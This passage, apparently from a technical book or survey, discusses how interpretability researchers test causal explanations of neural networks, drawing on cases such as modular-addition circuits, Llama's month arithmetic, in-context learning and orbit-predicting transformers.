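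Nobody can list every subnetwork of a large model, but the researchers trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working subnetworks in its last few layers. Those layers were as small as the ones in the other experiments, so the result is only modest evidence about large networks.

### When several explanations conflict

A computer can be described both as running an accounting program and as executing machine instructions, and nobody thinks one description refutes the other. Méloux and colleagues therefore count two explanations of a network as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of it.

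This seems too strict about where a value is located. In a calculator, the carry travels along a wire and a technician could change it at either end, so it is correct to locate the carry at both. Some of the 159 placements may be similar, with one unit computing a value and a later unit passing it on.

A system can also run two different algorithms at once. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, describes a system that does this and averages the two answers. An investigator who found only one of the algorithms would have a true but incomplete explanation.

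Two descriptions conflict if they predict different results for the same intervention. "*P* or *Q*" and "copy *P*" conflict because, when someone forces *P* to 0 and *Q* to 1, the first predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0. So a perfect score for one description may show only that the experimenter hasn't yet tried an intervention for which the other predicts a different result.

Méloux and colleagues set out several possible responses. Researchers could accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. They could instead tighten the criteria, for example by preferring the explanation with the fewest units. But that preference didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. A more promising rule would require an explanation to account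 for every unit, giving a causal reason for ignoring any it leaves out. Researchers could also require several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one score.

Perhaps no criteria will ever single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but predict the same motions. If two descriptions of a network predicted the same result for every possible intervention, it would be similarly hard to say what fact they differed on. But some of the rival explanations of the small networks predict different results for interventions that anyone could carry out.

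### When two descriptions count as the same

To say that a network has two explanations, we need to know when two descriptions are really one. Sun and Toneva propose that they are equivalent if every system that implements one also implements the other. This leads to a way of checking whether two networks share an algorithm without first finding out what the algorithm is:

1. Make variants of each network that do the task in the same way, for example by altering parts that don't affect its performance.
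2. Measure how closely a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to a variant of itself than to the other network. Repeat this with many variants, and let *s* be the average number of networks, out of the two, that are closer to their own variant.

The score is 1 − |*s* − 1|. If the algorithms are very different, each network is always closer to its own variants, so *s* is 2 and the score is 0. If the algorithms are the same, each network should be closer to its own variants only about half the time, so *s* and the score are both about 1.

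Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand and made a hundred networks for each. Four methods sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two rely on counting. One replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeats. Pairs of networks with the same method scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between a sorting method and a counting method.

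Two sorting methods count as the same algorithm if the description is just "sort the list and check it", but not if it includes the details of the check. The middling score of 0.43 reflects this.

Pairs of language models also gave graded results. On the task of completing sentences about two named people, models resembled others in their own family more than those in the other family. The average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier research that traced the models' methods by hand. But the procedure relies on linear maps, so two networks could get a low score because they store the same variables in different formats.

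Sun and Toneva prove that we can't avoid choosing a level of detail by calling two algorithms the same whenever they match at *some* level. Any two systems that give the same outputs match at the level of "this input leads to that output", so every pair of algorithms for a task would count as the same. Requiring the match to preserve every variable doesn't help much. If each system has one spare variable that affects nothing, a reversible map can pack all of one system's inner values into the other's spare variable, because a single decimal can encode any list of decimals.

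So we have to say how much detail the answer should include before we can ask which algorithm a network implements. Once we ask a specific question, such as whether the network sorts its list or counts, the answer depends on the network, not on our taste.

### A swap that works through an unused path

An interchange intervention can change the output as the algorithm predicts even when the swapped state doesn't normally carry the variable in question. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that the swap may have activated a path that the network doesn't normally use.

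Their simplest example is a network that returns whatever number it receives. For an input *x*, its three hidden units are

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*,

and its output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃.

The number reaches the output through *h*₃. The unit *h*₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit *h*₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input.

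Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden units are 1, 0, 1 in the base run and 5, 0, 5 in the source run. We can treat *h*₁ + *h*₂ as a single variable and copy its value from the source run to the base run. This raises the sum from 1 to 5, and a swap along that direction divides the increase equally between the two units. The hidden units become 3, 2, 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if *h*₁ + *h*₂ stored the network's input, but the swap produces it only by activating *h*₂, which is 0 in both original runs.

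Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that some parts of the model signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later parts use this signal to copy the other name. A layer of 3,072 units between these parts seemed to contribute almost nothing. That layer affects the rest of the model only through 768 numbers, so changes in at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the answer.

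The researchers nevertheless used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in this layer that controlled the position signal. For comparison, they looked for one in the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone, and a larger reduction means the model now tends to prefer the wrong name.

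| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the layer had a large effect on the model's preference, but swapping the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. This is what we would expect if swapping the direction alone works by activating a part that is normally dormant. Swapping the whole layer gives that part the value it would have in an ordinary run, so it stays dormant.

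The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in places where the model didn't seem to store them. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can create a path through a normally dormant direction, whether or not the fact is stored there.

### The reply from the method's inventors

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they reject the word "illusion" and treat such effects as discoveries about how networks spread information across units.

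Wu and colleagues use the three-unit network in one of their arguments. The test for an illusion is to remove the disconnected part of a direction and see whether the swap still works. But the direction of *h*₃, the genuine one, also has a disconnected part. Raising *h*₃ by 2 while lowering *h*₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, and the *h*₃ direction lies partly along this combination. When they remove that part and repeat the swap from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

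This result depends on the length of the direction that remains after the removal. It is shorter than the original, and Wu and colleagues use it without restoring the full length. At full length, the swap gives 5 and *h*₃ passes, contrary to their remark that restoring the length would make the problem worse. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this tiny hidden layer affects the output. At the shorter length, both directions fail. The test does not distinguish them at either length, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable here, though not quite for the reason they give.

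Inputs make a network's activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore. A genuine representation can therefore overlap with directions that have no effect, so the overlap alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

Wu and colleagues also think the effect in GPT-2 is too weak to count as a match. The swap changed only about 4% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a change in preference can be misleading. If a swap lowers the probability of one name from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the model's preference has gone, but its behaviour is practically the same. This is true, but GPT-2 normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, so removing 46.7% of its preference would reduce that to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues consider such a shift significant because several parts of the model contribute to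 the same signal, and three parts with this much influence would be enough to change the answer.

Wu and colleagues object that, in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and then tested it on the same pair. A direction that does well on one pair matches a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer". Wu and colleagues recommend learning the direction from many examples and testing it on others. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who presents a direction learned and tested on one pair as a discovery.

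The two groups agree about most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and got accuracies of about 70% in the running total and 4% in the doubtful layer. The groups disagree partly because they want different things from an explanation. Someone who wants to control the model can use a dormant path as well as any other. But the claim that a network follows an algorithm is about the steps it goes through when nobody intervenes, and a path that is active only during the experiment can't be one of those steps. For claims of this kind, Makelov and colleagues seem right to worry about dormant paths, even though their test doesn't always identify them.

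They admit that the distinction between genuine and misleading directions is artificial in the three-unit network, because re-describing its hidden layer with a rotation makes the misleading direction take over the role of *h*₃. But they argue that in a real model, such a re-description would have to mix activations from different components, which is much less natural.

### Parasites made of active parts

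The parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found are a more general version of the same problem. A parasite also combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with one that changes the output, but neither has to be disconnected or dormant. For example, gender seemed to control whether a verb was singular or plural in the Pythia model, but the model may well use its information about gender elsewhere, such as to choose between "he" and "she". Looking for unused directions could therefore miss the parasite.

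A linear map makes the connection by stretching the difference between two groups of inputs until it pushes the output across a threshold. This also stretches the differences within each group, so the map works only if each group is tightly clustered. Trained networks often cluster inputs this way, so parasites may be easy to find. In another test, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They found a map under which the topic, food or entertainment, appeared to control whether the model called the sentence positive or negative.

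The supposed carry in Llama's two-digit addition is harder to dismiss, because carrying is a sensible way to add. Earlier researchers had failed to find a carry using only rotations, so it was tempting to try a slightly richer class of maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then examined the problem in several other ways.

They moved the model's state around the plane formed by the two directions and recorded how the answer changed. Ordinary sums, with or without a carry, all lay in a region where moving the state didn't change the answer. The answer went up or down by ten only outside that region. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

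Deleting both directions raised Llama's error rate by only 0.3 percentage points. If the model had depended on them for the carry, and without them always assumed there was none, it would have gotten about 45% of its sums wrong, because with random digits 45% of sums have a carry from the ones column.

The most telling check by Sutter, Yao and colleagues was to look for algorithms that nobody would use to add. Carrying changes the answer by ten, so they tested whether they could make the same carry signal change the answer by each number from one to nine instead. They could, with at least 96.6% accuracy in every case. Since the search would have succeeded with almost any number, its success with ten is very weak evidence that Llama carries.

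None of this shows that Llama has no carry. The model might store one in a form that these maps can't find.

### What a convincing experiment should include

A successful swap shows that changing a state is *sufficient* to change the output, but not that the state is *necessary* for the network to do the task normally. To test whether it is necessary, an experimenter can delete the state, or replace it with its value from an unrelated input, and see whether performance suffers. The experimenter also needs to compare the result with random deletions, because almost any damage might cause a few errors.

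The kind of error is at least as informative as the number of errors. If a state holds the carry, deleting it should make the network answer 52 instead of 62 to 27 + 35, but still answer 55 to 21 + 34, which needs no carry. If both answers become wrong in unpredictable ways, the deletion has probably disrupted the network more generally.

If a model still performs well after a deletion, the result is harder to interpret, because some language models have backup parts that become active only when another part fails. Makelov and colleagues cite work by Thomas McGrath and colleagues that found this. An experimenter who suspects a backup could disable both parts at once. Swapping the whole component that contains the state also helps. If swapping the state has an effect but swapping the whole component has none, as in GPT-2, the experimenter should look for a dormant path.

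Running the search on an untrained network is a useful control. Makelov and colleagues mention an earlier case from image recognition, in which a popular group of methods for highlighting the important pixels in a picture gave similar results whether or not the network had been trained, so the methods can't have been revealing what the network had learned.

Testing rival algorithms can expose parasites, which a comparison with untrained networks may miss. The rivals should include both plausible algorithms, such as one that takes the steps in a different order, and ones that nobody believes, such as one that carries a three. The experimenter should then choose interventions for which the rivals predict different results, and run them on examples that the search never used. New kinds of input and further training can provide harder tests.

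If one algorithm passes and the others fail, the experiment has singled it out only from the algorithms tested, at the level of detail they share. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to decide which algorithms to test, so the network may use one that nobody has thought of.

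## Cases where a fitting description was checked against the network

Researchers have checked several descriptions that fit trained networks' answers very well, either by intervening on the networks or by testing them on new tasks. In one case, the obvious algorithm turned out to be the wrong description of the network.

### Counting months

When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 usually answers February. A natural description is that the model adds on a cycle of twelve, like the hour hand of a clock. Earlier researchers had found that language models store months and days of the week in circular arrangements of activations. Both the answers and this geometry suggested that the model finds a month by moving round a circle.

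Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, compared this idea with a rival hypothesis that Llama does an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February. Both methods give February, but only the second produces 14 as an intermediate step.

When the number of steps was no more than one full cycle, Llama answered 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most of its mistakes came when the answer had to loop back to the start, as in "two months after December". This slightly favours the rival description, in which Llama adds 12 and 2 to get 14 and then converts 14 into 2. The conversion is an extra step that can go wrong, whereas counting around a circle needs no such step. Llama also failed when asked explicitly for sums on cycles of 7, 12 or 24.

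Using distributed alignment search, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama combines the month with the number to be added in its eighteenth layer. They then swapped states between different kinds of question:

- They copied the state for the answer from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, which should make the model say February. Swaps like this gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as Llama answers correctly without any intervention.
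- They copied the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, which should make the model say 14. Swaps from months gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, if we count answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never made the model name a month.

The model also kept 3 and 15 apart, although both lead to March. They would share one position on a cycle of twelve, so this is strong evidence against the circle. Even when Llama answered a months question wrongly, the swap revealed the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October") 63% of the time. Many of Llama's mistakes therefore seem to happen when it converts the sum into a month.

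The activations do contain a circle of months. But where the model prepares its answer, a circle for the answer can't be reliably found until layers 22 to 25, after the addition, so a state can have the right shape for an algorithm without being used to carry it out.

Llama does "ordinary addition" by representing the sum on several repeating cycles, with lengths such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, rather than by adding column by column. For 18 + 4, the remainder is 0 on the cycle of 2 and 2 on the other three, and longer cycles can distinguish 22 from 2 or 42. This method needs no carry, which fits the doubts about the carry that researchers thought they had found in the same model. Llama's accuracy depends mostly on 28 units, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part left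 it at 86%.

It seems unlikely that the search found a false match created by the map itself, because Feucht and colleagues also learned directions from ordinary sums alone and used them to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to amplify the signal tenfold, however, which suggests that these directions don't fully control the answer. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February. Still, "adds on a cycle of twelve" seems to be correct as a description of the answers it is meant to describe, but not of the steps that produce them.

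### One algorithm or two?

Small networks trained only on *modular addition* do use circles. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing by a number *n*, so 8 + 6 is 2 when *n* is 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm one such network used, which became known as the "clock". Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that other networks used a different algorithm, the "pizza".

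Both algorithms place each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*n* and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. A network normally uses several frequencies at once. The clock adds the two angles to get *w*(*a* + *b*), which requires multiplying coordinates. It then gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

which is highest when *c* is correct. The pizza instead takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle at half the required angle. It then doubles that angle, and its scores are

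|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The extra factor doesn't depend on *c*, so it can't change which answer scores highest. But it makes the scores weak when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other. If *n* is 59, the numbers 0 and 29 give a factor of only 0.03 at frequency 1 and almost 1 at frequency 2. A pizza network therefore needs more than one frequency. The factor also lets an investigator tell the two algorithms apart by their scores, even though their answers are the same.

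*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues listed a layer's outputs for every possible input and so established that the layer doubles the angle. This did not show how the layer does it. An account of a network's steps can thus include a step known only from the match between its outputs and the description.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which concerns recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Within the range, only 10 meets both.

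A network unit whose response follows a wave of frequency 11 can supply a clue like this. If *n* is 66, the unit responds equally to the multiples of 6 from 0 to 60. If *n* is 67, which is not divisible by 11, the unit still responds to the same numbers, but the strength of its response falls from 1 at 0 to about 0.59 at 60. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of numbers an *approximate coset*. In their algorithm, units at several frequencies each pick out an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the network outputs the number that best fits all of them.

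Unlike the two earlier accounts, this one predicts how the number of frequencies grows with *n*. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if the frequencies are chosen at random, the network needs only a few more as *n* grows. By their formula, when *n* is 59, four frequencies are enough for at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by a tenth of the maximum score. When *n* is 5,900, eight are enough. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n* in clock, pizza and simpler networks.

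McCracken and colleagues also replaced the units of simple networks with fitted waves, and the networks still got every answer right across a wide range of training settings. In transformers, the later layers needed extra waves that depend on *a* + *b* directly. The prediction about frequencies does not hold for networks that have a single hidden layer and receive each number as a separate on-off input. These networks learn every available frequency, about *n*/2 of them. Adding a layer or letting the network learn its own code for the inputs changes this, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why the single-layer networks learn every frequency.

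The definition of an approximate coset is also broad enough to cover any run of neighbours on the reordered circle, however long, and a wave is always positive along such a run. Units that follow waves can therefore be expected to respond to approximate cosets, so the waves and the number of frequencies are the more substantial findings.

The clock and the pizza still differ at a finer level. The clock multiplies, the pizza averages, and their scores differ. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. The shared description is the useful one for predicting how many frequencies a new network will learn. It can't predict how confident the network will be about 0 + 29, because that depends on whether the network uses the clock or the pizza.

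### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model that reads "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →" may well answer 6, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and two descriptions of it attracted a lot of attention in 2022 and 2023.

One such description was *gradient descent*, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes a model's numbers, or weights, in the direction that most reduces its error. *When Context Sticks* (2026) recounts that Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how to build a single attention layer (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text) that performs one step of gradient descent. They also found that training could arrive at the same weights.

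The idea is easy to follow with the numbers above. Suppose the rule is "multiply by *s*", and start with *s* = 0. One step of gradient descent changes *s* to

η × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 10η,

where η is the size of the step. If η is 0.2, then *s* is 2 and the prediction for 3 is 6. We get the same prediction by adding up the example answers, 2 and 4, after weighting each by η times the product of its input and the new input. Attention layers compute weighted sums, so one layer can do this.

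The other description was Bayesian inference. Someone who expects *s* to be near 0, and who expects some noise in the answers, might estimate it as

(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) ÷ (1² + 2² + 1) = 1.67,

where the final 1 in the second bracket reflects how noisy the answers are compared with how much *s* varies. A gradient step with η = 1/6 also gives 1.67. The two methods agree on this prompt, but if we remove the second example, the Bayesian estimate is 1 and the gradient step gives 0.33. A model's answer to one prompt can't decide between them, but its answers to many prompts might.

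The early results held only in simplified settings. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues that, for a simplified transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, the best solution is a single step of a form of gradient descent. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the best-known Bayesian result, by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, does not show that models treat arbitrary prompts as Bayesian inference would.

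Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, made the Bayesian description much more specific. They trained transformers on three kinds of task. In one, each sequence lists balls drawn from an urn, and the network predicts the next ball. They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor is given the urns used in training and calculates which one the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor allows for an urn with any mixture of balls.

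Suppose training used only two urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After ten red balls in a row, the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. The generalising predictor gives it a chance of 11/12, or about 92%.

Networks trained on a few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalising one. In between, they generalised at first and later went over to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled a network's output as a mixture:

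output = *p* × (memorising prediction) + (1 − *p*) × (generalising prediction),

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ Δ*L* − Δ*K*.

Here *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training data than the generalising one, and Δ*K* is how much more complicated it is. They estimated each predictor's complexity from the size of its compressed code and data, and used another number, β, to set how heavily complexity counts. Early in training, the Δ*K* term is larger and the network generalises. As *N* grows, the Δ*L* term becomes larger and the network switches to memorising. With more tasks to remember, the memorising predictor becomes more complicated, so the switch comes later.

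For each kind of task, they chose α, β and γ to match the outputs of some networks, then applied the formula to networks trained under other conditions. Without using the weights, the formula accounted on average for 97% of the variation in outputs on the straight-line task (*R*²) and matched 92% of the networks' classifications. For the urns, its rank correlation with the networks' outputs was 0.97. It also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising would grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two times they measured deviated from the prediction.

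Wurgaft and colleagues think this success supports the description as an account of the networks. The success is good evidence that training balances accuracy against something like complexity. But the formula would hold whether or not any part of a network computes *p* or either of the two predictions, so it is still close to the as-if models that psychologists use for people. Wurgaft and colleagues have also tested the formula in detail only on sequences like those in training.

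Some researchers had called networks that generalise non-Bayesian, because memorising is the best strategy for the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, since generalising can be the best strategy for a learner that prefers simple solutions. This is reasonable, but it makes "Bayesian" a very flexible label, because someone can often find assumptions that make a behaviour optimal. The formula is more informative than the label because it could have failed to match the networks' behaviour.

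Evidence about the insides of these networks is more limited. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* discusses experiments from 2026 in which Agarwal, Dalal and Misra compared small transformers with exact Bayesian predictions. It concludes that a network can approximate these predictions in controlled tasks, and that its internal organisation partly corresponds to selective retrieval of information. Other researchers have identified parts of language models that match patterns in the prompt or carry a compact summary of the task. These findings can be consistent with the Bayesian description, because the pattern-matching parts might be how a network approximates Bayesian predictions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tries to connect the Bayesian description to the internal workings of large models, with one Bayesian account of both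 learning from prompts and direct changes to activations.

### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999.

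The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although a network that already relied on Newton's law should do this easily, since the force follows from the masses and the distance. The researchers searched for a formula that matched the predicted forces and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced Newton's law every time.

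Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks usually chose legal moves. After further training to reconstruct the board, they often produced the wrong board, but it frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The networks seemed to have kept as much information about the board as they needed to choose a legal move.

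Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the further training destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the network's weights unchanged and looked for the force with a simple linear readout of its activations. In tests outside the range of the training data, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91. After further training of the whole network, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force. The extra training data included only one stellar mass, and the network lost some information about speed and distance but kept its information about mass.

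Further training can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested a network that predicted simulated supernovae badly. A linear readout of the supernovae's energy had an average error of 140%. Further training reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the answer during the test.

This is a serious objection to using further training as the only test. But the readout shows that information about the force is present, not that the network uses it to predict orbits. The evidence for Newton's law itself is also weaker than the correlation suggests. The readout's average error was 24.5%, and the formula the researchers extracted from it contained the correct 1/*r*² term plus another term they treated as noise.

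Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, give a different reason for the original failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out accurate distances. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added, and varied how many earlier positions the networks were given.

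Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If the time step Δ*t* is short,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (Δ*t*)² × *GM* × current ÷ *r*³,

where *r* is the distance from the sun and *GM* sets the strength of gravity. For example, let *GM* be 1 and Δ*t* be 0.2, and suppose that a planet has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The formula puts it next at (0.980, 0.199), which is where a circular orbit would take it. A network that sees many positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear readouts to look for both kinds of quantity, and got these *R*² scores:

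| Quantity | Network that sees 2 positions | Network that sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions also made more accurate predictions. A network therefore doesn't need Newton's method to predict accurately, and may do better without it.

These readouts may not show that a network uses Newton's method. The formula can be rearranged to give the force as a combination of three neighbouring positions, so a readout might recover the force from any network that stores those positions accurately. The case for Newton's method is stronger when a network is given only two positions, because it can't predict the next one without computing the gravitational term in some form. For networks given more positions, it would help to change the supposed force inside the network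 and check whether the predicted path bends as Newton's law requires.

### Predicting mistakes from inner states

If a model gets its answers by a certain algorithm, checking whether it is still using that algorithm should help us predict when it will go wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama 3 with eight billion weights, using five tasks for which earlier work had proposed all or part of an algorithm.

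One task is to say whether a price lies between two limits. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one, and then combines the results. The most successful method works like this:

1. Use distributed alignment search to find the states that correspond to the algorithm's variables, on ordinary questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Take a new question, perhaps with prices in lira instead of dollars.
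3. Copy one of these states from the new question into several of the old ones, and check whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts.
4. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new question is correct.

The method doesn't need any examples of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues compared it with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its answer, and with readouts trained to recognise correct answers. They scored each method by how often it would rank a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. These are some of the results on altered questions:

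| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy before and after | Copying inner states | Model's confidence (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, new currency | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Choosing between two people's names, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 |
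| Following an instruction, longer text | 97%, 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 |

Copying inner states was the best method for eight of the ten alterations, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. It helped most when the task had a clear algorithm. The exam's subjects, which range from law to algebra, share little except the multiple-choice format, so the known algorithm describes very little of what the model has to do. On unaltered exam questions, the model's confidence was slightly more informative than its inner states.

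States with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted mistakes better, but the connection disappeared when the accuracy was close to 1. Some states in early layers passed the swapping test almost perfectly and still predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They recommend preferring the state that better predicts mistakes when two states do equally well in swaps.

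### Why some descriptions carried over to new cases

Researchers can sometimes predict how a network will behave in new cases without knowing its inner steps. Wurgaft and colleagues never looked at the weights, but their formula also held for networks trained under new conditions. The formula describes how training conditions affect behaviour, and they tested it by changing those conditions. Like other as-if models, it may be less useful for predicting the effects of damage to a network.

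The orbit case shows why a good fit can mislead. The network's predicted paths obeyed Newton's law, but so did the paths it was trained to imitate, so any network that copied them well enough would have fitted the law. A description that comes from the training data needs a test whose result the data didn't already guarantee. Further training on forces was such a test, but it was flawed because it changed the network.

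Knowing a network's inner structure was most useful where it explained a pattern of success and failure. Llama's separate conversion step explains why it does worse when a date passes the end of the year. A network that combines clues from different frequencies needs only a few more frequencies to add on a much larger cycle, and the way it combines them explains why. In the orbit networks, the number of positions each network had access to helps explain which quantities were easiest to read from its activations, but does not yet show whether the network used them.

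In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the early states passed the swapping test but were of little use for predicting when the model would fail. This result supports Geiger and colleagues' advice to study implementation together with prediction.

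## What a system's goals contribute

When Llama names the wrong month, its answer is a mistake because the person who asked wanted the right one. The calculation alone doesn't determine which answers are mistakes. People use goals like this to help decide which parts of a system's behaviour an algorithm has to account for and which outputs count as errors. A goal can also be part of the description, as when someone says that a chess program is trying to win. Whether the system itself contains the goal matters only in that case.

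### Choosing what to explain

McClamrock argues that we usually need some idea of what a whole system does before we can tell which details of its machinery matter. Someone who thought the heart was for making noise, rather than pumping blood, would concentrate on the resonant frequencies of its chambers. Someone who took a computer for a radio transmitter would measure its clock signals and ignore the difference between the voltages that stand for 0 and 1. Their reports could be entirely true and still miss the pumping and the computing.

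What a part does also depends on the system around it. In a carburettor, the same valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. The same instruction to store a number may save a carry during addition at one point in a computer program and add a letter to a line of text at another. Nobody could tell from the instruction alone whether it was part of a method of addition.

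A goal also covers cases nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child succeeds at Premack's same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we suggest that the child uses the two-comparison algorithm. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should succeed when arrows replace the faces. A child who failed would have learned something narrower. This is a fair test only because we take the task to be about sameness in general. If the task were to sort one particular set of cards, failing with arrows would be irrelevant.

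The goal doesn't identify the algorithm, though, since both methods of summing the numbers from 1 to *n* serve the same purpose.

### A network that is almost right

Geiger and colleagues ask what to say about a network that almost matches a simple algorithm. Suppose a network has learned the shapes-and-faces task with ten facial expressions, but its state for "the faces match" also occurs when one face is worried and the other surprised. The network handles 98 of the 100 ordered pairs of expressions correctly. For the other two, its final answer is wrong whatever the shapes are.

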